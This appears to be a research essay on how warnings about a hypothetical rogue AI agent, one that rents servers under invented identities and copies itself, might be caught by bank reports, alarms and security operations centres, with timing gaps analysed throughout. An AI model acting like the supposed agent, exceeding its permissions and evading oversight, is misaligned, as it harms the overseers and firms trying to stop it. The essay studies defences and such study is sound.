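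In an earlier RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) examined four consequences that a violator might fear. World opinion might turn against it, and the injured country might react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. Iklé argued that the risk of detection would not deter a violator that expected to gain more than it lost.

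Only part of this carries over to rogue agents. Public disapproval may have no effect on an AI system, and it is unclear whether the prospect of punishment would. The argument about deterrence applies better to the companies that operate such systems. The closest parallel for the agent itself is Iklé's third consequence, restoration, which here means taking back the accounts, money and computers it has acquired. An alert does not lead to any of this if the provider decides to keep a suspicious customer rather than lose the business.

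The political scientist Richard Betts reached a similar conclusion from the history of surprise attacks. His *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that major failures of warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. His book *Surprise Attack* (1982) makes the same case about wars of the mid-twentieth century. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, from the US Army War College's press, cites research that found clear warnings before the Korean War, the Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American leaders largely failed to recognise these warnings while pursuing other policies.

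Habitually dismissing warnings can be reasonable. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. People came to him every year with predictions of war, and he always denied them. He was wrong only twice, about the two world wars, so his record was excellent when measured by accuracy but not by the consequences of his mistakes.

False alarms can also make the people who raise them less persuasive. According to Betts, Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. He could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October. The source is a personal communication from another scholar, so this account is better as an illustration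 than as proof.

Some apparent false alarms may have been successes. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that an attacker may call off its plans after losing surprise, which makes the prediction of an attack look mistaken. A provider could face the same problem with rogue agents. If it holds an order to check it and the agent abandons the account, its records will show a lost customer and no harm. Managers who judged the check by such records would conclude that it mostly annoyed people.

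Betts's evidence has a selection problem, because historians study famous disasters far more than warnings that led to a quiet, sensible response. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures and treats decision-makers' receptiveness as one dimension of a spectrum. The stakes also differ, since mobilising an army is expensive and may provoke the enemy, while closing one account costs little. Betts's argument is therefore more worrying for decisions like shutting down a company's most profitable AI system than for routine decisions at a payment processor.

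This difference in cost also suggests a partial answer to the base-rate problem. An alert can justify a response even if it is probably false. Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. If a short pause costs an innocent customer $20 and the alert has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, the pause is worthwhile when it would prevent more than $20,000 of harm from a rogue agent. Permanently closing an account costs an innocent customer much more, so it needs stronger evidence, such as alerts from several firms.

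A firm or government can also decide in advance what it will do. A provider might commit to suspending any new account that two other firms have flagged, and name the employee who must do it. Staff would then not have to decide under pressure whether to act, or argue about lost revenue while the agent was still working. Betts would probably expect only modest gains, since he regards most procedural reforms as impractical or as sources of new problems. Such a rule also applies to false alarms, and the managers who wrote it can set it aside when innocent customers complain.

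## Experiments on how people respond to false and rare alarms

Axelsson had to guess how security staff would respond to false alarms. Researchers have since tested people on unreliable alarms, email attacks, alert triage and the supervision of AI agents. The results suggest that people respond more slowly or less often to alarms that are often wrong. Separately, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they look at every case.

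### Alarms that are often wrong

Designers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation from normal, because they would rather have false alarms than miss an emergency. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* summarises studies in which frequent false alarms made operators trust the system less and respond more slowly and less often.

James Bliss and colleagues described one pattern in these responses as probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the share of alarms they expect to be real. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* explains the idea with two buttons, one that wins 70% of the time and one that wins 30%. Always pressing the better button wins 70% of the time, but pressing each in proportion to how often it wins succeeds only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The paper disputes that people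 match by default.

If 30% of alarms are real and a person answers 30% of them without knowing which, 70% of the real ones go unanswered. The strategy that won with the buttons would be even worse here, because it would mean ignoring every alarm. Ignoring them all is better than answering them all only if missing a real alarm is less than about 2.3 times as bad as answering a false one (0.7 ÷ 0.3), which is unlikely with a rogue agent.

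*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how people respond to alarms when they can check them before deciding, as they usually can. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while also watching a gauge. They had to press a key when the gauge left a safe range, and they needed some mental arithmetic to tell whether it had. Each student did 80 half-minute trials, and the gauge left the range in 40 of them, which counted as failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded falsely 32 times. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

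The group with false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect alarm and 0.91 seconds on the same trials for the group with no alarm. Their alarm never missed a failure, yet they responded more slowly than students who had none. They still responded to 93% of true alarms, and to 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer from the delay that they were double-checking the gauge.

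The group whose alarm missed most failures watched the gauge themselves and caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed. Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is continuing with other work when it is silent. Missed failures reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. Students whose alarm gave false alarms followed the target worse than those with the perfect alarm even before any alarm sounded, although silence from their alarm always meant that nothing was wrong.

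This doesn't mean a cloud provider should prefer a detector that misses most rogue agents. The students could make up for a poor alarm because they had only one gauge to watch, but nobody can watch ten million sessions. The groups also had only about eight students each.

Ignoring alarms can make people better at their other tasks. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a tracking task similar to flying and a display that warned of nearby aircraft. As more of the warnings became false, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the tracking task. A manager who judges analysts by their other work could therefore think they are improving when they are neglecting alerts.

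### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The best evidence against a "cry wolf" effect comes from air traffic control. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. Each alert warned a controller that two aircraft might come too close together, and 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses or more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

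In Dixon's experiment, 32 of the 72 alarms in the false-alarm group were false, or 44%. That share was almost the same in both studies, so it cannot explain why the results differ. A better explanation is that controllers follow the aircraft all the time, so an alert mostly confirms something they have already seen, while the students had to turn away from another task and do arithmetic. False alerts may also be easier to forgive in air traffic control, since two aircraft that trigger one have probably come fairly close. Controllers are also trained professionals who know that a mistake could kill people.

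The field study is limited because it compared only five facilities and did not assign controllers to them at random. False alerts can also be much more common than in that study. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reported that 313 of 315 alerts in one West African system were false over 11 months. Controllers who respond reliably when half of the alerts are real might respond less reliably when almost all are false.

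An analyst at a cloud provider is probably more like the students, because the analyst often knows nothing about the customer before the alert and has to interrupt other work to check it. The provider could reduce the difference by putting the identity document, payment history and server order on one screen, so that checking takes seconds.

### Real cases that are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching pictures for a target missed it 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when one in 100 did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports these figures and lists later experiments that found the same effect with letters, driving hazards and medical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

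Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, found the effect in a simulated office job. Participants handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because software that blocks most attacks makes people worse at spotting the rest. At the 1% rate, though, each participant received only three attacks.

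Blocking still helps despite the paradox. Suppose 100 attacks reach people who miss 7% of them, so seven succeed. If software blocks 90 of the attacks and people then miss 30% of the remaining ten, three succeed. The software cuts the number of successful attacks by more than half, but not by the 90% its blocking rate would suggest.

The same loss of attention would make the four-step agent harder to stop. If analysts missed 30% of the alerts it set off, the probability of stopping it with a 2.5-day response would fall from 0.58 to 0.43. The 30% figure comes from experiments in which people searched pictures, and analysts reading alerts could do better or worse. Rogue agents would probably be much rarer than any target in these experiments.

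The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling participants whether they had answered correctly, but this also produced more false alarms. A firm could do something similar with test alerts, but more innocent customers would come under suspicion.

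In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but a target's frequency still affected their performance more than its reward. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 participants' searches for targets that appeared in 10% and 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If that is also true of analysts, shorter shifts may help more than better instructions.

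### People supervising AI agents

More recent experiments test people who review an AI agent's work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that passing the check did not guarantee that the code was correct.

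Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than others. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. A firm would therefore do better to judge reviews by the time they took than by the reviewers' confidence.

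A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The one-of-11 result comes from only six people, and over the whole experiment participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

In three studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checking an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

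Deciding in advance what an agent may do could spare people from judging each action. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only the cases that an AI model referred to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

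The people who wrote rules blocked fewer of the unwanted actions than those who judged every action, by about 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for the group that judged every action. If a provider wants to commit to suspending suspicious accounts, its managers may likewise write a rule that only tells staff to ask them.

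The third group saw only the actions that their own rules sent back to them, so the comparison does not show that writing rules made people careless. Some of the unwanted actions were also fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. No participant had real money or data at stake, and Yan ran the study alone, without ethics review.

### Triage with an AI assistant

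An AI assistant can ease the shortage of attention by sorting alerts before people see them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested one such assistant, a Microsoft product, with 167 security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the assistant. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it labeled malicious at the front of the queue. A third saw the emails in the same order without knowing that an AI system had chosen it.

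Bono estimates that analysts with the assistant found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from letting the assistant close the emails it judged harmless, so that people never read them. The estimate assumes that the assistant makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 original emails. With 80% accuracy and more malicious emails in the queue, the factor falls to 3.1.

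Bono gave some emails false verdicts to see how analysts handled the assistant's mistakes. When the assistant labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those working without the assistant. When it labeled a harmless email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict were not significantly more likely to get the email wrong than those without the assistant. Each analyst with the assistant saw only one false verdict of each kind and had been told that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, so some deference was reasonable.

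Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that people gain little from reviewing emails the assistant has cleared. But the analysts without the assistant caught 83% of the malicious emails that it would have cleared. A firm that has people review a random sample of cleared cases should therefore hide the assistant's verdict from them.

Some systems triage alerts without a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a test of its own system, AIDA, on 1,247 security alerts. AIDA took an average of 12.7 seconds per alert and left 18.4% of them for investigation. At that percentage, a team that receives 120 alerts a day and can investigate 100 would have about 22 to investigate.

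Of the alerts that AIDA dismissed, 99.3% were harmless, but about seven were attack alerts. The percentage is also a poor guide when attacks are very rare. If one alert in 1,000 is real, software that dismissed every alert would score 99.9%. A firm looking for rogue agents would need to know what share of the real alerts the software dismissed.

### Months of work, wrong stops and pressure from managers

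Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while an analyst may read alerts for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides some evidence on longer periods, from 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As its 400 reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. The study measured approvals rather than missed defects, so some of the increase may be justified trust.

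Participants in a laboratory also lose little by stopping something by mistake. Bono's analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one, so they had a reason to be suspicious. An analyst who suspends an innocent company's servers may lose the firm a customer and have to explain why. Real stakes could also make people more careful, as they may for air traffic controllers. The experiments therefore don't show whether analysts at a real provider would stop a rogue agent more or less often than volunteers would.

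*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI systems at work is only beginning. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that software practitioners may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

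Some users stop approving actions altogether and let the agent act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had done this. Some of these users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often this choice ends badly. But they include a choice that experiments usually leave out, since volunteers can rarely switch the prompts off and rarely have a manager who would like them to.

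## What happens to suspicious-activity reports

Banks' records of what happens to alerts when the stakes are real cover a much longer period than any experiment. A bank can lose a customer by acting on a false alarm and face a large fine for missing a crime. American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the year to September 2025, about 13,000 a day, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that keeps the national database of these reports. The number has roughly doubled since 2019, when it was more than 2.3 million, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. For Britain, the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* give a total of 866,616 in the year to March 2025, more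 than four-fifths of them from banks and similar firms.

Banks and investigators disagree about how useful these reports are, mostly about how many get used. With a rogue agent, how soon they get used matters at least as much.

### From the bank's software to an investigator

Suppose the agent from the four-step example starts moving money into its payment account, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. The agent needs three more days to get copies of itself running on rented servers.

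The bank may not have to report a rogue agent's activity at all. According to GAO, American banks must generally file a SAR only when the suspicious activity totals at least $5,000, and an agent that rents a few servers may need less than that. If the sum is large enough, an analyst reviews the alert but will probably close the case without filing a report. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts and filing 640,000 SARs in 2017. That is one report for every 25 alerts, although staff may combine several alerts in one report.

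The same group later calculated that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, while FinCEN had estimated 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) had each bank divide the hours its SAR staff worked in a year by the number of SARs it filed, so the higher figure includes time spent on alerts that didn't lead to a report. If there are still 25 alerts for every report, that is about 51 minutes per alert. These figures cover only working time; a case can also wait in a queue between steps.

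The law allows such waits. American banks have long had 30 calendar days to file, starting when they have reason to suspect a crime rather than when their software raises an alert. They have up to 60 days if they can't identify a suspect. Banks must also phone law enforcement at once about a violation that needs immediate attention, such as an ongoing laundering scheme. An analyst who recognised a rogue agent could do that, but the agent's payments would probably look like ordinary fraud, and a bank can't treat every suspected fraud as an emergency.

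Once the bank files the report, it goes into FinCEN's database. GAO describes teams of federal, state and local investigators who meet monthly to review the reports from their area. The FBI runs a monthly search for reports related to its open cases and emails the results to the agents in charge. Database users can also ask to be notified when a new report names a particular person. The monthly search and the notices help only if investigators already have a case or a name, and they would have neither for a new AI agent using an invented identity. The FBI also runs software over every report to look for new cases, but someone would have to program it to detect signs of a rogue agent.

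An investigator who selects a report can get the supporting documents from the bank without a subpoena. Following the money to other banks is slower. An official at one agency told GAO that identifying a suspect's banks and getting their records by subpoena can take weeks to months. FinCEN can also ask thousands of institutions to search for a named suspect, but it generally sends these requests every two weeks and gives them 14 days to reply. If a request just misses one batch, the answers could take four weeks.

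The agent would have finished long before then. If the bank filed 30 days after the alert, the copies would already have been running for 27 days. Filing faster would not help much by itself. If the bank filed on the day of the alert and the local team met every 30 days, there would be a one in ten chance that the next meeting fell within the agent's remaining three days. Even then, the team would have to pick this report out of the others, find the servers and get someone to shut them down before the three days ran out.

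### How many reports lead to anything

The lowest well-known figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute. Among surveyed banks that record law enforcement follow-up, the median share of SARs that received it was 4%. A later Bank Policy Institute press release said that only about 4% of all 640,000 reports "resulted in any follow-up". The survey doesn't support that claim, because the median describes the middle bank rather than the reports as a whole, and it excludes banks that kept no records.

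The survey also counted only follow-up that banks knew about. If an investigator learns enough from a SAR without contacting the bank, the bank has nothing to record. The banks also had an interest in a low number, because they pay for the system and many want lighter requirements. The 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people on this kind of compliance.

FinCEN's figure is much higher. According to GAO, FinCEN reported in December 2019 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of all SARs. "Reviewed" probably means little more than viewed or downloaded, which FinCEN can track. A report that an investigator closed after ten seconds would then count the same as one used to build a case. FinCEN runs the database and had an interest in showing that people use it.

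The two figures are compatible because investigators open many reports without contacting the bank. Neither figure measures the action rate, which probably lies between them.

Between November 2019 and March 2020, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and about 57% responded. GAO estimated that 72% of those who had conducted investigations from 2015 to 2018 had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. These include suspicious-activity reports (SARs) and the routine reports that banks file on cash transactions above $10,000. Of the people who used the reports to start investigations, 93% had at least occasionally found reports that pointed to new suspects.

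GAO had no stake in the result, although the people it surveyed get the reports for free. The larger problem is that GAO counted how many people use the reports, which doesn't show how many of the reports get used. Every investigator in the country could find something helpful in the database each week even if most of the reports in it never helped anyone.

FinCEN's figures for the FBI show how a small share of SARs can matter to a large share of investigations. In the FBI's program on complex financial crime, 38.8% of active investigations had a link to a SAR or a cash report. Across the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 SARs named someone the FBI was investigating, which is equal to 0.4% of a year's filings. That percentage is far too low as an estimate of how many reports are useful, because it leaves out every other agency and any later use.

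A link also doesn't prove that the report helped. In fiscal year 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the US tax agency's criminal investigation division had at least one filing about the main suspect. Two-thirds had a cash report, which the owner of a busy restaurant might generate without doing anything wrong. The share of investigations that began with a filing, 11.7%, is a better measure of influence. Nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious-activity report.

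A 2021 law required the Justice Department to report every year on how often these filings contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had supplied those statistics, and that agencies largely did not collect them. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that the government still had no comprehensive data on the outcomes of investigations into illicit finance. It gives partial figures, such as 971 defendants found guilty in fiscal year 2022 after being charged under money-laundering laws. Comparing that number with the 4.3 million SARs filed that year would be unfair, because investigators also use SARs in cases of fraud, drug trafficking and other crimes.

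Surveys of satisfied users cannot replace this evidence. FinCEN reports that 91% of about 1,400 respondents found the data valuable, but it warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results. Its surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates between 2% and 10%, according to GAO. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that law enforcement will always value more information over less. Cato has a reason to be critical, because it wants the government to obtain warrants for these searches, but the objection is a good one.

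### Why an unread report can still be useful

Investigators mostly use SARs as an archive, so a 4% follow-up rate is less worrying than it would be if each report were a call for immediate help. Investigators and their software searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025. A report that nobody opens in its first year may, in its third year, give an investigator the phone number of a suspect's business partner.

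Many weak reports can also add up to a strong case. Investigators reviewed 16,172 filings, or about 440 per case, in 37 successful prosecutions that law enforcement agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards. Hardly any of these filings could have justified an investigation alone. Award nominees are not typical cases, so they show the archive at its most useful. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) likewise collects British cases in which SARs started or informed an investigation, all chosen as good examples.

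Agencies can also find patterns in old reports. In August 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports about suspected human smuggling from the previous three years. It found that money services businesses, such as firms that transfer cash abroad, had filed about 97% of them. The National Crime Agency describes using SARs to study suspicious activity before and after an event such as a terrorist attack.

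A count of arrests misses some of the benefits. In GAO's survey, 61% of people who used the reports in investigations had at least occasionally found some that helped them narrow or drop an inquiry. At least 74% of users said they had no other source for the same information, or only a less efficient one. Reporting may also deter some criminals from using banks, but nobody can count the crimes this prevents.

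The archive defence is convincing for money laundering, and it helps explain why governments put up with so many reports. In Takáts's model, needless reports make the useful ones harder to pick out. This is a serious problem for someone reading reports as they arrive, but it matters much less to someone searching a database by name, because a million irrelevant reports barely slow the search. A database that works well as an archive can therefore still be useless for warning an authority.

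Banks also have strong reasons to keep filing. In 2018, Greg Baer complained to a Senate committee on behalf of the banking industry that examiners judge banks by numbers such as how many alerts they generate and SARs they file (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on three firms.

Recent American reforms have not yet reversed the growth in reports. FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, but filings still rose slightly that year. Raising the $5,000 reporting threshold would reduce them more directly. A FinCEN analysis cited by GAO found that doubling it would have cut the number of SARs in 2018 by 21%. Reviewers would have more time for each remaining report, but the missing reports would be about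 small sums, so a rogue agent that needs only a few servers would be easier to overlook.

### When the harm comes within days

An archive of suspicious-activity reports is useful against launderers partly because they tend to keep laundering money. If police arrest a launderer after three years, they still prevent his later crimes, and a court may recover some of the money. In the tax investigators' cases that involved these reports, 98% of prosecutions ended in conviction and the average sentence was 42 months.

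Delay is much more damaging with an agent that copies itself. An investigator who reads the SAR a year later may learn how the agent got its money, which could help banks recognise the next one. But no court can imprison the copies, and closing the original account would do little if they had by then found other ways to pay for their servers.

The archive could help sooner if someone had already discovered the agent in another way. Suppose a cloud provider catches one of ten copies and gives the police the name on its account. The police could search the archive for the other nine accounts in minutes. But the banks would still have weeks left to file, so on the third day the archive might contain no reports about those accounts.

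The search would also need something that connects the agent's accounts. A search can work well when investigators have a name. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent financial institutions 6,883 names and received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per name. But this kind of search would not connect ten accounts under ten invented names unless the agent had reused an address or phone number.

American law lets registered financial institutions share information about suspected laundering or terrorism with each other without waiting for the police, but only about 65,000 SARs in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. The Bank Secrecy Act does not cover cloud providers as financial institutions, so a bank could not use this arrangement to ask one about a suspicious server order. The bank also could not tell the provider that it had filed a SAR, because the reports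 are confidential. Like a silent flag, this confidentiality avoids alerting the agent, but it also prevents the bank from warning the company that could turn off the servers.

Authorities can work faster when a firm asks them about a particular payment. In Britain, a firm that suspects money laundering can ask for consent before it goes ahead with the payment. The authorities take 2.8 days on average to decide, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by CILEx Regulation, which regulates lawyers. FinCEN has a separate program for recalling stolen payments.

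Authorities can also act faster by separating the most urgent reports from the rest. British firms file about 2,400 SARs a day. In the year to March 2025, the National Crime Agency passed 1,101 reports about terrorist finance to counter-terrorism police, about three a day. A small team could read three reports on the day they arrive and still have time to investigate them. The figures don't include how quickly the police acted or how many relevant reports the sorting missed.

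### Reports about AI agents

An authority that received alerts about rogue AI agents would face some of the same problems, including how to categorize reports so that investigators can find them. Human trafficking and human smuggling did not have their own categories on the SAR form until 2018. GAO found that investigators had no systematic way to find reports about them before then. FinCEN had encouraged banks to use common terms in the written part of the form, but banks still described similar activity in different words, which made keyword searches less effective. A bank that suspected an AI agent today would probably tick a box for fraud or identity theft. A separate box for AI agents would make such reports easier to find, but only if bank staff knew when to tick it.

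The firms that can see the most of what an agent does may also report the least. Businesses that described themselves as IT or software companies filed 46 of the 866,616 British SARs, while cryptocurrency exchanges filed 14,153. Money laundering is rarely a software company's concern, so the low count is not necessarily a failure on their part. But an authority that relied on the existing system would learn a lot about an agent's payments and almost nothing about its servers.

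Despite the volume of SARs, a government could pay for enough staff to read every one soon after it arrives. If reading one takes ten minutes, fewer than 450 full-time staff could read all 4.8 million in a year, far fewer than the 14,000 people at 19 banks who helped to produce them. Investigating the reports would take far more people. Reports about AI agents would probably be much rarer at first, so a new authority could read them all from the beginning.

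A new authority would also need to record what happened after each alert. The American agencies had decades of reports but could not supply the statistics Congress wanted, because they had not built their systems to connect a report with the outcome of a case. The new authority could log when each alert arrived, when someone first read it and when anyone acted on it. Most figures about SARs measure whether anyone used a report. That is the right measure for an archive, but a warning system also needs to measure speed, because an alert that someone acts on after 30 days may be worth no more than one that nobody opens.

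The 30-day deadline is the part of the system least worth copying. It gives banks time to write a thorough report, which is valuable to someone who may read it years later. An alert about an agent would be more useful as a short message sent within the hour, even if it left out most of the details and often proved wrong. The firm could send the full account afterwards.

A cloud provider can also suspend the suspicious account itself before it sends the report, which makes the authority's speed less important. The authority would no longer have to stop that copy of the agent, and could use the report to look for the others.

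## What security operations centres do with their alerts

A cloud provider can suspend a suspicious account within hours only if someone on duty recognises the problem and has permission to act. At many companies that job belongs to the security operations centre (SOC). SOCs don't have to wait for a 30-day deadline, and some record to the minute when an alert arrived and when an analyst acted on it. Researchers have analysed years of these records from two SOCs, and others have interviewed SOC staff.

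### A shift in a SOC

An analyst starting a shift takes over a queue of alerts. Many come from network sensors whose rules each describe traces of a known kind of attack. A central system combines related alerts, and junior analysts triage them first.

Most SOCs have a playbook, a written procedure that lists what the analyst should check and whom to call. The last step is containment, which can mean blocking a connection, disabling an account or taking a machine off the network.

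Who carries out that last step depends on who runs the SOC. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports interviews with 21 people in seven SOCs. In one company's own SOC, an analyst with a doubtful case could turn around and ask the manager, who sat three feet away. Five of the seven SOCs belonged to firms that monitor other companies' networks for a fee. A lead analyst at one of these firms said, "We don't have the authority to shut down communications." The firm warns the customer, who decides what to do. A cloud provider that hires a contractor to watch its systems at night may therefore respond more slowly, because the contractor has to phone the provider and wait for someone to answer.

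### What 14 million alerts turned out to be

The most detailed measurements come from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research centre with more than 17,000 active users and a SOC of nine people. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between 2018 and 2022. In the first part of that period, it raised about 135,000 a day.

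By December 2020 the SOC had installed a system that automatically blocks the source of certain alerts. From then until July 2022 there were about 25,000 alerts a day, and the system handled 45% of them. That left about 13,800 a day for the nine staff. If all of them had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert.

Yang and colleagues worked with the SOC's analysts to find out what had caused the 14.4 million alerts of this second period.

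| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Innocent activity that matched a rule | 48.9% |
| Failed attacks | 27.4% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |

The 1,114 alerts in the last row came from only three attacks. One attack produced 1,101 of them, and the other two produced 13 between them in 20 months. In one of those two, somebody was using an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. This set off a single alert on a day with almost 25,000, and the analysts found it.

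They could do so because the SOC had written a rule for mining after an earlier intruder mined on the centre's computers without triggering an alert. A single alert can be enough if the rule describes something that innocent users rarely do. A provider could not write such a rule for rogue AI agents today, since nobody agrees on the signs, but might be able to write one after the first case.

The monitor also missed attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks that the SOC knew of from 2018 to 2022, analysts discovered seven through the monitor's alerts. Account owners or other users reported two, and other people or tools revealed the remaining two. The monitor could have missed more, since the 11 include only attacks that somebody noticed. It did worst when an intruder took over a real user's account and did very little with it. An account that a rogue agent opened under an invented name would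 be even harder to discover, because it would have no real owner to complain.

These figures come from one SOC with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual machines. But few organisations let outsiders compare their alerts with their break-ins, so there is little better evidence.

### Three and a half hours on a November morning

In one of the three attacks, almost three and a half hours passed between the first alert and the server being cut off. At 3:42 a.m. on 10 November 2021, an intruder got into a badly configured server at the centre. At 3:44 the server started contacting hundreds of outside machines, and the monitor raised its first alert. About 1,100 more followed. At 7:11 an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. About an hour later the SOC confirmed that the intruder had downloaded a malicious file, and that evening it restricted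 access to other servers with the same weakness.

Detection came two minutes after the break-in and the response almost three and a half hours after it, so faster detection could have saved two minutes at most. The automatic blocking system did more to limit the damage, because it cut off the intruder's search for other weak machines inside the centre around 4 a.m., three hours before a person acted.

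About a month earlier, the intruder's address had set off five alerts by probing the centre's machines on five different days. It would be unfair to blame the SOC for not following them up, because the blocking system stopped more than 720,000 addresses that were doing similar things over the 578 days of the second period.

The slow start that morning fits a pattern in the SOC's older records. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. They discovered the most on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays. The SOC is staffed around the clock, but with fewer people at night. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose these hours on purpose. An AI agent that never stops would do most of its work outside working hours even without choosing to, because a 40-hour working week leaves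 about three-quarters of the week uncovered.

Even so, the SOC discovered 66% of successful attacks on the day they began. That would be fast enough to stop the agent in the four-step example, which still has a day and a half of work left when it reaches the last check. Investigating an attack took much longer, an average of 53 days in the 28 cases since 2016 with usable dates. Analysts can shut down one account without fully understanding the attack, but they need to understand much of it to find the same agent's other nine accounts.

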